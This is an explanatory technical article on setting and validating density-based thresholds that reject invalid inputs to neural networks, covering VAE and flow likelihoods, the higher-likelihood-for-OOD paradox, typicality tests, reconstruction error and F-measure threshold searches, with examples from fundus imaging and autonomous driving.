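# Setting and validating density-based thresholds for rejecting invalid inputs, in medical imaging and autonomous driving

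## What a rejection gate does and what counts as an invalid input

A rejection gate scores each input before it reaches a machine-learning model and blocks those whose score crosses a threshold. In a hospital, a gate might stop a chest X-ray sent by mistake to a program for reading eye photographs. In a self-driving car, it might flag a camera frame unlike anything in the training footage. A gate is density-based when its score comes from a generative model, a model of what the training data look like. The main attraction of such a model is that engineers can train it without collecting examples of bad inputs. They still have to choose the threshold, which determines how many good inputs the gate rejects and how many bad ones it lets through.

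### Why a neural network answers everything

Ordinary software can usually reject invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a function for the square root of a positive number, which should raise an error when it receives a negative one. A neural network normally has no such check. An image classifier computes one number per class from the pixel values, and a softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. If every class is an animal, all of the probability goes to animals, whatever the picture shows. So when a user submits a photograph of a car, another example from the paper, the classifier returns the name of an animal and raises no exception.

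The same thing happens in eye clinics. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical-AI company VUNO, concerns programs that read fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. Pictures of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can enter the workflow by mistake, and the diagnostic program may still output a probability for them.

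A classifier's confidence often stays high on invalid inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because training reinforces only the features that separate the training classes. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

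Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. VUNO's gate is also a classifier, trained to separate fundus images from everything else. Its accuracy on separate test data was at least 98.5%, but that test included skin photographs and endoscopy images, which were also in the training data as image types. A trained gate suits a clinic that can list the invalid inputs it is likely to receive, while a density-based gate is meant for settings where nobody can list them.

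### From image to refusal

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) sketches the arrangement in a few lines of code. A detector examines the input. If the input passes, the network processes it; otherwise, the program returns an error. The detector consists of a generative model, a score and a threshold.

A generative model estimates how images are distributed, whereas a classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image. Much of the work on gates uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image to the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution over short codes. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and turns it into an image. Because the code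 is usually much smaller than the image, the VAE cannot simply copy pixels, and training favours features that recur in the training images, such as the round field and dark border of a fundus photograph. The VAE tends to reconstruct images without those features less accurately.

That loss of accuracy gives the simpler of the two common scores. *Reconstruction error* is the difference between an image and its rebuilt version, typically the sum of squared pixel differences. The other score rests on *likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigns to an image, which should be high where training images are common. A VAE does not yield the exact likelihood cheaply, so practitioners often work with a lower bound on its logarithm:

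log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

x is the image, z is the code, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for that image, and p(z) is the standard distribution from which the model draws codes to generate new images. E is an average over codes from the encoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the image well, and the second subtracts a penalty when the image's code is unusual.

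Reconstruction error is closely related to the first term of the likelihood bound. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder's output follows a normal distribution with variance τ², this term equals the average of −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2τ²) plus a constant, where g(z) is the rebuilt image. When τ² is fixed, the average is the squared reconstruction error with its sign reversed and its scale changed. A gate that uses only reconstruction error therefore omits the bound's penalty on unusual codes.

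Either reconstruction error or negative log-likelihood can serve as the *anomaly score*, with higher values marking more suspicious inputs. Neither is fully reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that generative models often assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs and can reconstruct anomalous medical images accurately.

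The gate then compares the score with a fixed threshold t. It accepts the input if the score is at or below t and refuses it otherwise. The system needs a fallback for refused inputs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) mention discarding the prediction or referring the case to a human. A clinic can also retake the image. A car at speed has nobody available to review the input, so its fallback has to be something like handing control to the driver or stopping safely.

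### Out-of-distribution, invalid, misclassified

What should the gate refuse? The literature contains three answers, and they are easy to confuse because they often pick out the same inputs.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An *invalid* input lies outside the domain the model was built for. Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from that domain. A *misclassified* input is one for which the model returns the wrong label. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated detecting misclassified and OOD inputs as related problems and used the same score for both, the classifier's highest softmax probability.

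Researchers use the term OOD inconsistently. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most mean new classes, but some also include *covariate shift*, a change in appearance that leaves the correct label the same. The standard example is a scan from a new hospital scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to be tested on distinguishing such scans from familiar ones, because medical training sets are often small and a model may not handle the change. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model that handles images from another hospital than one that flags them. Under the definitions used here, a readable scan from a new scanner is OOD but valid, so rejecting it is an error. Rejection may still be prudent if the diagnostic model fails on that scanner, but the reason would then be misclassification, not an invalid input.

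An input can be out of distribution (OOD) and still be valid. Riccio and Tonella had people and two VAE-based gates judge the validity of the same artificial images. Some were handwritten digits altered by DeepXplore, a program that changes pixels to make a classifier fail. The training digits all had black backgrounds, but many of the altered ones did not. On the images where both human assessors agreed, the SelfOracle gate refused 60 of the 75 that people could read as digits and accepted all 18 that they could not. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, another generator produced patchworks of familiar textures that meant nothing to people, and both gates accepted them. These are hard cases by design. Over the whole study, the gates matched human judgement 78% of the time.

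Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is different from detecting inputs that a model will misclassify. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gradually brightened small photographs and found that a classifier's accuracy fell. At double brightness, it still classified 80% of them correctly, compared with 94% of the originals. If the brightened images count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would reject all of them, including the 80% that the classifier got right. The same classifier also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which a perfect OOD detector would accept because they are in-distribution.

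*Invalid versus misclassified inputs.* A valid input can still be misclassified. DLFuzz, a second pixel-perturbing program in Riccio and Tonella's study, adds faint noise to images of digits. People agreed on 99 of its 100 images, judging all 99 to be digits and reading nearly all of them as the original digit, but the classifier had mislabelled every one. SelfOracle accepted all 99, which was correct because they were valid, but did not help catch the classifier's errors. More rarely, a model can give the right output for an invalid input. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) shows a power-grid photograph with so much artificial snow that even experts could not find a fault in it. The image is invalid, but a fault detector that reports "no fault" may be right by luck.

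Guérin and colleagues argue that errors are the only target that matters for safety. They simulated a perfect OOD detector and counted the classifier's mistakes that it would not reject. Even when all the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector did not reject more than 7% of the mistakes in the median experiment, because those mistakes occurred on in-distribution images. This share would be higher if the test set contained fewer novel images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, likewise want detectors to reject whatever the model gets wrong.

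This seems right as a goal for the whole system, but not as a standard for a density-based gate, which has no way to meet it. The generative model is trained separately from the classifier and uses none of its outputs, so it cannot identify a normal-looking image that the classifier gets wrong. The gate measures distance from the training data, and its owner usually wants it to protect against invalid inputs. Validity is therefore the standard used below, and errors on valid inputs need other safeguards.

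It is not always clear whether an input is valid. For house-number images, the two assessors in Riccio and Tonella's study agreed on only 68% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the generator, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the rest. The assessors were crowd workers, which is fine for digits but would not be for brain scans. Validity also depends on the model the gate serves. VUNO's study counts ultra-wide-field photographs of the retina as non-fundus, though an eye doctor would find them readable, because its gate serves programs for standard colour photographs. Even so, human judgement remains the reference. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) recruited 364 people to judge validity instead of using automated validators, partly because such validators check only for resemblance to the training data.

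### Counting the errors

Dola and colleagues report error rates for a VAE gate whose valid inputs were house-number digits and whose invalid inputs were small photographs of animals and vehicles. The gate refused 2.4% of the valid images and let through 6.19% of the invalid ones. Suppose 1,000 images arrive and 100 of them are invalid, a proportion chosen only for illustration. In whole images, the expected result is:

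| | Gate refuses | Gate accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid inputs** | 22 | 878 | 900 |
| **Invalid inputs** | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| **Total** | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Six quantities come out of this table:

- The *false rejection rate* is the share of valid inputs that the gate refuses: 22 of 900, or 2.4%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of invalid inputs that it refuses: 94 of 100.
- The *miss rate* is the share of invalid inputs that it accepts: 6 of 100. Detection and miss rates add up to one.
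- The *invalid-input rate*, π, is the share of all arrivals that are invalid: 10%.
- *Rejection precision* is the share of refused inputs that really are invalid: 94 of 116, or 81%.
- The *accepted-invalid share* is the share of accepted inputs that are in fact invalid: 6 of 884, or 0.7%.

The false rejection, detection and miss rates are each calculated from a single row, so changing π alone doesn't affect them. Rejection precision and the accepted-invalid share combine both rows, so they depend on π.

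Few papers use these names. Most use the terms "true positive" and "false positive", but they differ on which class is positive. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of threshold selection, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) call unsafe inputs positive and warn that the reverse convention exists. Sometimes the convention differs even for the same gate. Riccio and Tonella reversed it when they tested the validator that Dola and colleagues had built.

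| Study | "Positive" means | A "false positive" is |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | invalid | a valid input refused |
| Riccio and Tonella | valid | an invalid input accepted |
| Zhu and colleagues | in-distribution | an OOD input accepted |
| Dang and colleagues | misclassified | a correct prediction refused |

The popular measure FPR95 is easy to misread. Zhu and colleagues define it as the false positive rate on OOD inputs when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so it is the miss rate at a false rejection rate of 5%. Gutbrod and colleagues also report FPR95 but define OOD as the positive class. Taken literally, their version would always equal 5%, so they must treat in-distribution inputs as positive for that one number. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence-based detectors on ImageNet classifiers, which means that, on average, the detectors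 accept more than 60% of OOD images while rejecting 5% of in-distribution ones. All figures from here on use the terms of the 1,000-image table, regardless of the terms in the original papers.

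## What likelihood and reconstruction error measure, and where they mislead

Dola and colleagues' gate caught most invalid images when the valid images were house numbers and the invalid ones were small photographs. If the two groups are swapped, a gate that rejects images with low likelihood accepts the house numbers, because a generative model trained on such photographs tends to give house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. Neither likelihood nor reconstruction error measures validity directly, and for some pairs of valid and invalid inputs, no threshold separates them.

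### Formulas for the main scores

The *negative log-likelihood* is −log p(x), and some models give it exactly. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the values before it, and the score adds up one term per value:

−log p(x) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, converts the image into a code f(x) of the same size, using a function that also runs backwards. Training pushes the codes towards a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal one. The score is then:

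−log p(x) = −log p_z(f(x)) − log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For a VAE, the negated likelihood bound is an upper bound on this score. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) notes that denoising diffusion models also give only a bound, whereas score-based diffusion models allow a close estimate of the likelihood itself.

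Papers often report likelihood in *bits per dimension*, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. This is the negative log-likelihood divided by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image.

*Reconstruction probability*, which An and Cho proposed in 2015, keeps only the first term of the VAE's bound. The encoder supplies L codes for the image, and the score averages over them:

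−(1/L) Σₗ log p(x | zₗ)

If the decoder outputs a Gaussian mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² for each pixel, that pixel adds (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ, plus a constant, to the negative log-likelihood. An error of a given size therefore raises the total less where the predicted variance is larger.

For an image x with d pixel values, an encoder e and a decoder g, *mean squared reconstruction error* is ‖x − g(e(x))‖² / d, which weights all pixels equally. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include this error without the division by d among the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a reinforcement learning benchmark, and warn that it is not a calibrated probability of abnormality. An error of 0.02 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the errors on valid images.

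### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score images of house numbers from SVHN. They repeated the test with a model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), which they used to score handwritten digits (MNIST).

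| Glow trained on | Scored on | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | new CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | new FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

Over 3,072 values, a gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300 in density. The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. In the reverse case, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Dola and colleagues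 tested this easier direction.

For a gate, this failure is worse than a high error rate because adjusting the threshold doesn't fix it. Suppose engineers set t so that the gate refuses the 5% of valid photographs with the highest scores. The house numbers have low scores, so they pass. Lowering t enough to catch them would also refuse most of the valid photographs. Refusing inputs with high likelihoods instead would catch the house numbers but let through any input to which the model assigns a very low likelihood.

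Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple statistics. The two image sets have roughly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it. If log p is approximated by a quadratic around that shared average x₀, the expected advantage of the house numbers is

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where Σ is the covariance of each set and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, the log-density curves downwards around x₀, like the top of a hill. The house numbers' variances are also smaller in all three colour channels. Two negatives multiply to a positive, whatever weights the network has learned. The approximation is crude, but it made a prediction that held up: moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets. Images of one constant colour scored best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.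 So a gate built on this score would find a washed-out photograph less suspicious than the original.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) adds that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in any image, and learn much less about the content of the training images. It also reports that changing a flow's architecture can push it towards learning content. Stronger models alone have not removed the problem. Ding and colleagues trained a score-based diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and still found higher likelihoods for house numbers. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports the same paradox in speech synthesis models, so it isn't confined to images.

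### Why the densest point is not a typical one

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a higher density than photographs. An ordinary normal distribution behaves similarly when it has many dimensions.

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the negative log-density is ‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the density is highest at the centre. However, the squared distance of a random draw from the centre averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). With d = 3,072, nearly all draws land in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density in the shell, but there is so little volume near the centre that draws almost never land there. If the negative log-density is used as the score, the centre lies 39 standard deviations below the average draw. A gate that rejects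 only high scores would accept the centre, because its score is the lowest possible.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, concluded that a gate should check whether an input's score is *typical*, and refuse scores that are too low as well as too high:

refuse x if | −log p(x) − H | > ε

H is the model's entropy, estimated as the average score of the training images. The anomaly score is the distance from that average, and ε replaces t. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) describes the same idea as an upper and a lower threshold. In that version, the test's p-value is the share of training images whose scores fall outside those thresholds, which equals the false rejection rate.

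The test works much better on groups of images than on single ones, because averaging M scores shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on batches of house-number images. At a false rejection rate of about 1%, the test caught 42% of pairs and 100% of batches of ten. A gate that must judge each image separately would likely do worse than the test did on pairs.

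Typicality also fails when valid and invalid inputs have similar likelihoods. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the scores of CIFAR photographs peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces. The photographs' average score was even closer to H than the average for new faces, so any ε strict enough to reject the photographs would have rejected the faces too. Detection can also depend on the choice of model. After training on images of clothing, PixelCNN caught about 1% of batches of letter images at every batch size, while a VAE caught 99% of batches of two.

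Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typicality explanation, which assumes that house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but are rarely drawn from it. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even with unlimited samples, so the true density of house numbers should be zero and the model's high value is an error. On this view, when typicality tests work, they do so by compensating for a badly estimated density.

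Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt the assumption that the two sets don't overlap, because even the slightest Gaussian noise on the pixels gives every possible image a density above zero. The disagreement matters for deciding what to improve, because if estimation error is to blame, a better model should eventually fix the problem. The diffusion result from Ding and colleagues suggests that better models of pixels have not fixed it yet, but doesn't rule out that they eventually will.

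### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density would leave a difficulty, according to Le Lan and Dinh. A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how the data are recorded. If an invertible function f re-expresses the data, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

If a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and all values are equally common, its density is 1 throughout that range. If we store the square root of the brightness instead, as z = √x, the density becomes 2z. A dark pixel stored as 0.1 then has density 0.2, and a bright one stored as 0.9 has density 1.8. A threshold that rejects low-density values would now reject dark pixels first, even though the scene hasn't changed.

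Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. One re-encoding makes the density the same everywhere, so neither the one-sided rule nor the typicality test can separate normal inputs from anomalies. Another can give every point any chosen positive score, under mild conditions. In two or more dimensions, a third can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Le Lan and Dinh also built an example from individual pixels, mostly near-black, with a few white ones and an even rarer shade of dark grey. People would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the density rule flags the dark grey ones because their true density is about ten times lower.

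Camera settings and image compression are also choices of encoding, so a density threshold is valid only for images prepared in one particular way. Two teams with perfect models of the same scenes could reject different images at the same false rejection rate just because their cameras store brightness differently.

### A ratio of two densities

A ratio of densities avoids the coordinate problem, because the correction factor appears in both and cancels. It is also the best possible test when the distribution of invalid inputs, q, is known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no rule with the same false rejection rate detects more inputs from q than refusing x whenever q(x)/p(x) exceeds a constant. (The costs of the two kinds of error determine which constant to use.)

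A density-based gate estimates only p, the density of valid inputs, and not q, the density of invalid ones. Rejecting inputs with low p(x) matches the ratio rule if q is uniform, meaning that invalid inputs are spread evenly over all possible arrays of pixel values. Almost all such arrays look like static, so a uniform q poorly describes the invalid inputs the gate will receive, such as house numbers and misdirected X-rays.

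In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, valid inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and invalid inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. At a 5% false rejection rate, a density gate rejects everything below -1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 52% of the invalid inputs. At the same rate, the ratio rule rejects only values above 1.645 and catches 64%. The density gate catches fewer because half of its false rejections fall below -1.96, where there are almost no invalid inputs.

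The example also shows that a model can reject invalid inputs better even though it fits the valid ones worse. If the model wrongly places the mean of the valid inputs far to the left, its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, and rejecting low-density inputs is then equivalent to the ratio rule. Li and colleagues point out that the ideal mean for detection is minus infinity, which describes the valid inputs terribly. When they tested flows of different sizes on celebrity faces, the flows with better likelihood on faces were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

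The engineer has to guess q. Researchers have used a model of deliberately corrupted training images, a general-purpose image compressor, or a broader set of images that includes the valid ones. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such ratios are a principled method, not just a patch for likelihood. That seems right, but the ratio is guaranteed to be the best test only against the chosen q. A review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), likewise notes that such methods succeed if the assumed form resembles the real out-of-distribution data.

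Some guess about what invalid inputs look like is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score of a single input, there are invalid distributions on which the test does no better than chance. Moving the probability of all the images that share a certain score onto just a few of them produces such a distribution. This changes how often each image appears but leaves the distribution of scores the same, so the detection rate equals the false rejection rate at every threshold.

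### Why an autoencoder can copy what it has never seen

Using reconstruction error relies on a different assumption, that a network trained to compress only valid images will reconstruct others badly. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) tested this on handwritten digits, training each autoencoder on a single digit and treating the other nine as unfamiliar. A network that was trained on zeros and compressed each image to 16 numbers reconstructed some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the new zeros. A threshold strict enough to reject those digits would also reject about half of the valid inputs.

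An autoencoder's decoder can produce only a limited family of images, which form a surface in the space of all images. Reconstruction error measures roughly how far an input lies from that surface. In the simplest case, the autoencoder compresses each image to one number, and the surface is a straight line through the training data. A point on that line has zero error even if it is far from every training image.

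Changing the size of the code doesn't solve this. With a very small code, the network reconstructs even valid images badly, and as the code grows, the network comes closer to copying any input. Denouden and colleagues measured how many unfamiliar digits passed when the gate refused 5% of the valid ones. They also tried adding the *Mahalanobis distance* of the code to the reconstruction error. This is the code's distance from the average training code, adjusted for how much the codes vary in each direction.

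| Numbers in the code | Zeros valid: error only | Zeros valid: combined | Twos valid: error only | Twos valid: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 75.1% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 6.8% | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 95.9% | 34.3% |
| 16 | 8.8% | 1.4% | 100% | 26.3% |
| 64 | 28.1% | 2.0% | 100% | 27.7% |
| 512 | 96.7% | 84.2% | 100% | 97.7% |

*Miss rates at a false rejection rate of 5%.*

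A code size of 8 worked best when zeros were the valid digit, but when twos were valid, it let through almost all invalid images. An engineer with only valid images could not have discovered this. When ones were valid, reconstruction error alone missed less than 1% of invalid images at every code size, perhaps because a network trained only on single strokes learns little that it can use to reconstruct other digits.

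The combined score restores something like the VAE bound's penalty on unusual codes. It usually helped, but for fives, with a two-number code, the miss rate rose from 27% to 66%.

The twos also show that a high *AUROC* does not guarantee a usable threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen valid one, so 50% is no better than guessing. With 16 numbers in the code, reconstruction error alone reached an AUROC of 83% for twos. With the threshold set to falsely reject 5% of twos, it still missed every unfamiliar digit, because the worst-reconstructed twos had larger errors than all of the other digits.

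### Scoring features instead of pixels

A more promising approach keeps the same score but computes it on features of the image instead of the image itself. A pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned from a large image collection, turns each image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers called *features*. The generative model then learns the density of the features of valid images. In Le Lan and Dinh's terms, using an encoder is a choice of coordinates, in the hope that images with similar content end up close together.

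Ding and colleagues first tried this on the pair of datasets where earlier models had failed. Using features from a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the diffusion model correctly gave house numbers a lower likelihood than the photographs. They then used ImageNet photographs as the in-distribution set and tested four other image collections. The table gives averages over the four.

| Encoder | Trained with labels? | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false rejection |
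|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 95.2% | 22.8% |
| DINOv2 | no | 93.2% | 32.2% |
| DINO | no | 87.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet50d | yes | 83.2% | 66.8% |
| MAE | no | 63.8% | 80.2% |

The encoder made far more difference than the detector. With DINOv2, a simple measure of distance to nearby training features did about as well as the diffusion model, with a miss rate of 30.5%. The earlier failure returned with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its AUROC on nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection was 41%, worse than guessing. The encoder also has to suit the domain. On microscope images of tissue, where tumours were the unfamiliar inputs, the miss rate was 97% with an encoder trained on everyday photographs and 45% with one trained on tissue.

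Li and colleagues doubt that features can solve the problem, because an encoder may not have learned the differences that matter. When they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the AUROC for detecting dogs was 54%. To find the limit for any detector, they trained a classifier directly on the features of both ImageNet and unfamiliar images, information no real gate would have. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a difficult test set.

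The other reason is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of invalid input. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but the directions that improved detection of one set of unfamiliar images worsened it for others.

The two groups also disagree about whether a better density model makes a better gate. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that detection was better when the likelihood was more accurate. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to ResNet-50 features and found that detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. Both results can hold, since whether accuracy helps may depend on the encoder. An accurate covariance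 gives great weight to directions in which valid images barely vary, and with some encoders those directions may have nothing to do with validity.

More recent work supports the emphasis on the encoder. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared two detectors on 59 combinations of encoder and task, covering images and text. One was the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all valid features. The other, ReSCOPED, is a typicality test that uses a small diffusion model to calculate

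T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where z is the list of features, s is the gradient of the log-density, and κ measures how sharply the log-density curves downwards. For a standard normal distribution, T is close to 1 in the shell where the draws lie and 0 at the centre. ReSCOPED refuses inputs whose T is unusual for valid data, on either side. With weaker encoders, the better detector depended on the dataset. With the strongest ones, both detectors did well and the gap between them became negligible. On a hard pair, with CIFAR-100 photographs as valid and the similar CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% without labels or further training of the encoder.

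That confirms the practical gain but doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection. Better features reduce the overlap between valid and invalid inputs, but any threshold will still misclassify some inputs where the two overlap, and the amount of overlap depends on the invalid inputs. In Ding and colleagues' experiment with DINOv2, a single threshold set to reject 5% of ImageNet photographs missed 1.8% of the iNaturalist images and 63% of those in ImageNet-O, a collection closer to the training data.

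## How the threshold is chosen, with and without examples of invalid inputs

When the scores of valid and invalid inputs overlap, every threshold misclassifies some inputs, and engineers have to decide which errors to accept. Many choose the threshold by eye. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes practitioners who rely on intuition or visual inspection and then can't say how often their threshold will flag a normal input by mistake.

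More systematic methods depend on the data available. Engineers who have some invalid inputs, or a dataset that can stand in for them, can search for the threshold that best separates these from valid inputs. If they have only valid inputs, they can still control the false rejection rate by fitting a curve to the scores or ranking them.

### Searching with stand-in invalid images

Dola and colleagues built their gates to check programs that generate test images for neural networks, because a failed test means little if the image is invalid. For each set of valid images, they chose a second dataset to serve as the invalid examples, which had to have the same image dimensions but entirely different categories. They used pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) for handwritten digits (MNIST), and photographs from CIFAR-10 for house numbers (SVHN).

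They trained a VAE on the valid training images and calculated the reconstruction probability of every image in both groups. They then tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest *F-measure*, the harmonic mean of rejection precision P and detection rate D:

F = 2PD / (P + D)

The F-measure is high only when precision (P) and detection rate (D) are both high. A gate that rejects every image has a detection rate of 100%, but its precision equals the share of invalid images in the pool.

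The house-number gate was tested on 26,032 house numbers and 10,000 photographs, which served as the invalid inputs. At the chosen threshold, it rejects 2.4% of the house numbers (about 625) and 93.81% of the photographs (about 9,381). Rejection precision is therefore 9,381 out of 10,006, or 93.8%, about the same as the detection rate, which gives the published F-measure of 0.94. Invalid inputs made up 28% of the pool only because of the sizes of the two test sets. A different mix would change the precision and could move the best threshold.

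Dola and colleagues repeated the search with PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN.

| Valid images | Stand-in invalid images | Model | False rejection rate | Miss rate | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | FashionMNIST clothing | VAE | 0.3% | 1.42% | 0.99 |
| MNIST digits | FashionMNIST clothing | PixelCNN++ | 0.14% | 0.56% | 0.99 |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | VAE | 2.4% | 6.19% | 0.94 |
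| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | PixelCNN++ | 2% | 10.66% | 0.92 |

They then applied the gates to images from three test generators. On average, the VAE gates classed 42% of the generated images as invalid, including every image from the DeepConcolic generator. This may not be the true share of invalid images, because people judging similar images often disagreed with the gates.

The two gates also gave different results on DLFuzz's faintly noisy images. The VAE gate rejected between 36% and 46% of them for three of the four digit classifiers, but less than 1% for the fourth. The PixelCNN++ gate rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. Yet both gates had separated ordinary digits from clothing almost perfectly. Good results on the stand-in images did not determine how either gate would treat a different kind of unusual image.

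### How the stand-in set determines the threshold

Suppose that anomaly scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for valid inputs, a mean of 6 for the stand-in images, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, the F-measure is highest at a threshold of about 3.0, where the gate rejects 0.1% of valid inputs. If the engineers instead choose stand-in images that are harder to tell apart from valid ones, with a mean score of 3, the best threshold falls to about 1.5 and the false rejection rate rises to 7%, even though the model and the valid inputs haven't changed.

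The easier set gives better-looking results but may make the threshold too lenient. At a threshold of 3.0, half of any invalid inputs whose scores average 3 would pass.

Riccio and Tonella call the choice of stand-in set critical and warn that a set overlapping with the valid images causes many false alarms. In their study, the F-measure gate, tuned against CIFAR-10, accepted 51% of the house-number images altered by DeepXplore, while SelfOracle, which sets its threshold from valid images alone, accepted 99%. They explain that nearly all of the altered images had features found in 99.99% of the training images, while the F-measure gate classed about half as more like CIFAR-10. The threshold rule may not be the only cause of the difference, since the two gates also used different VAEs and scores.

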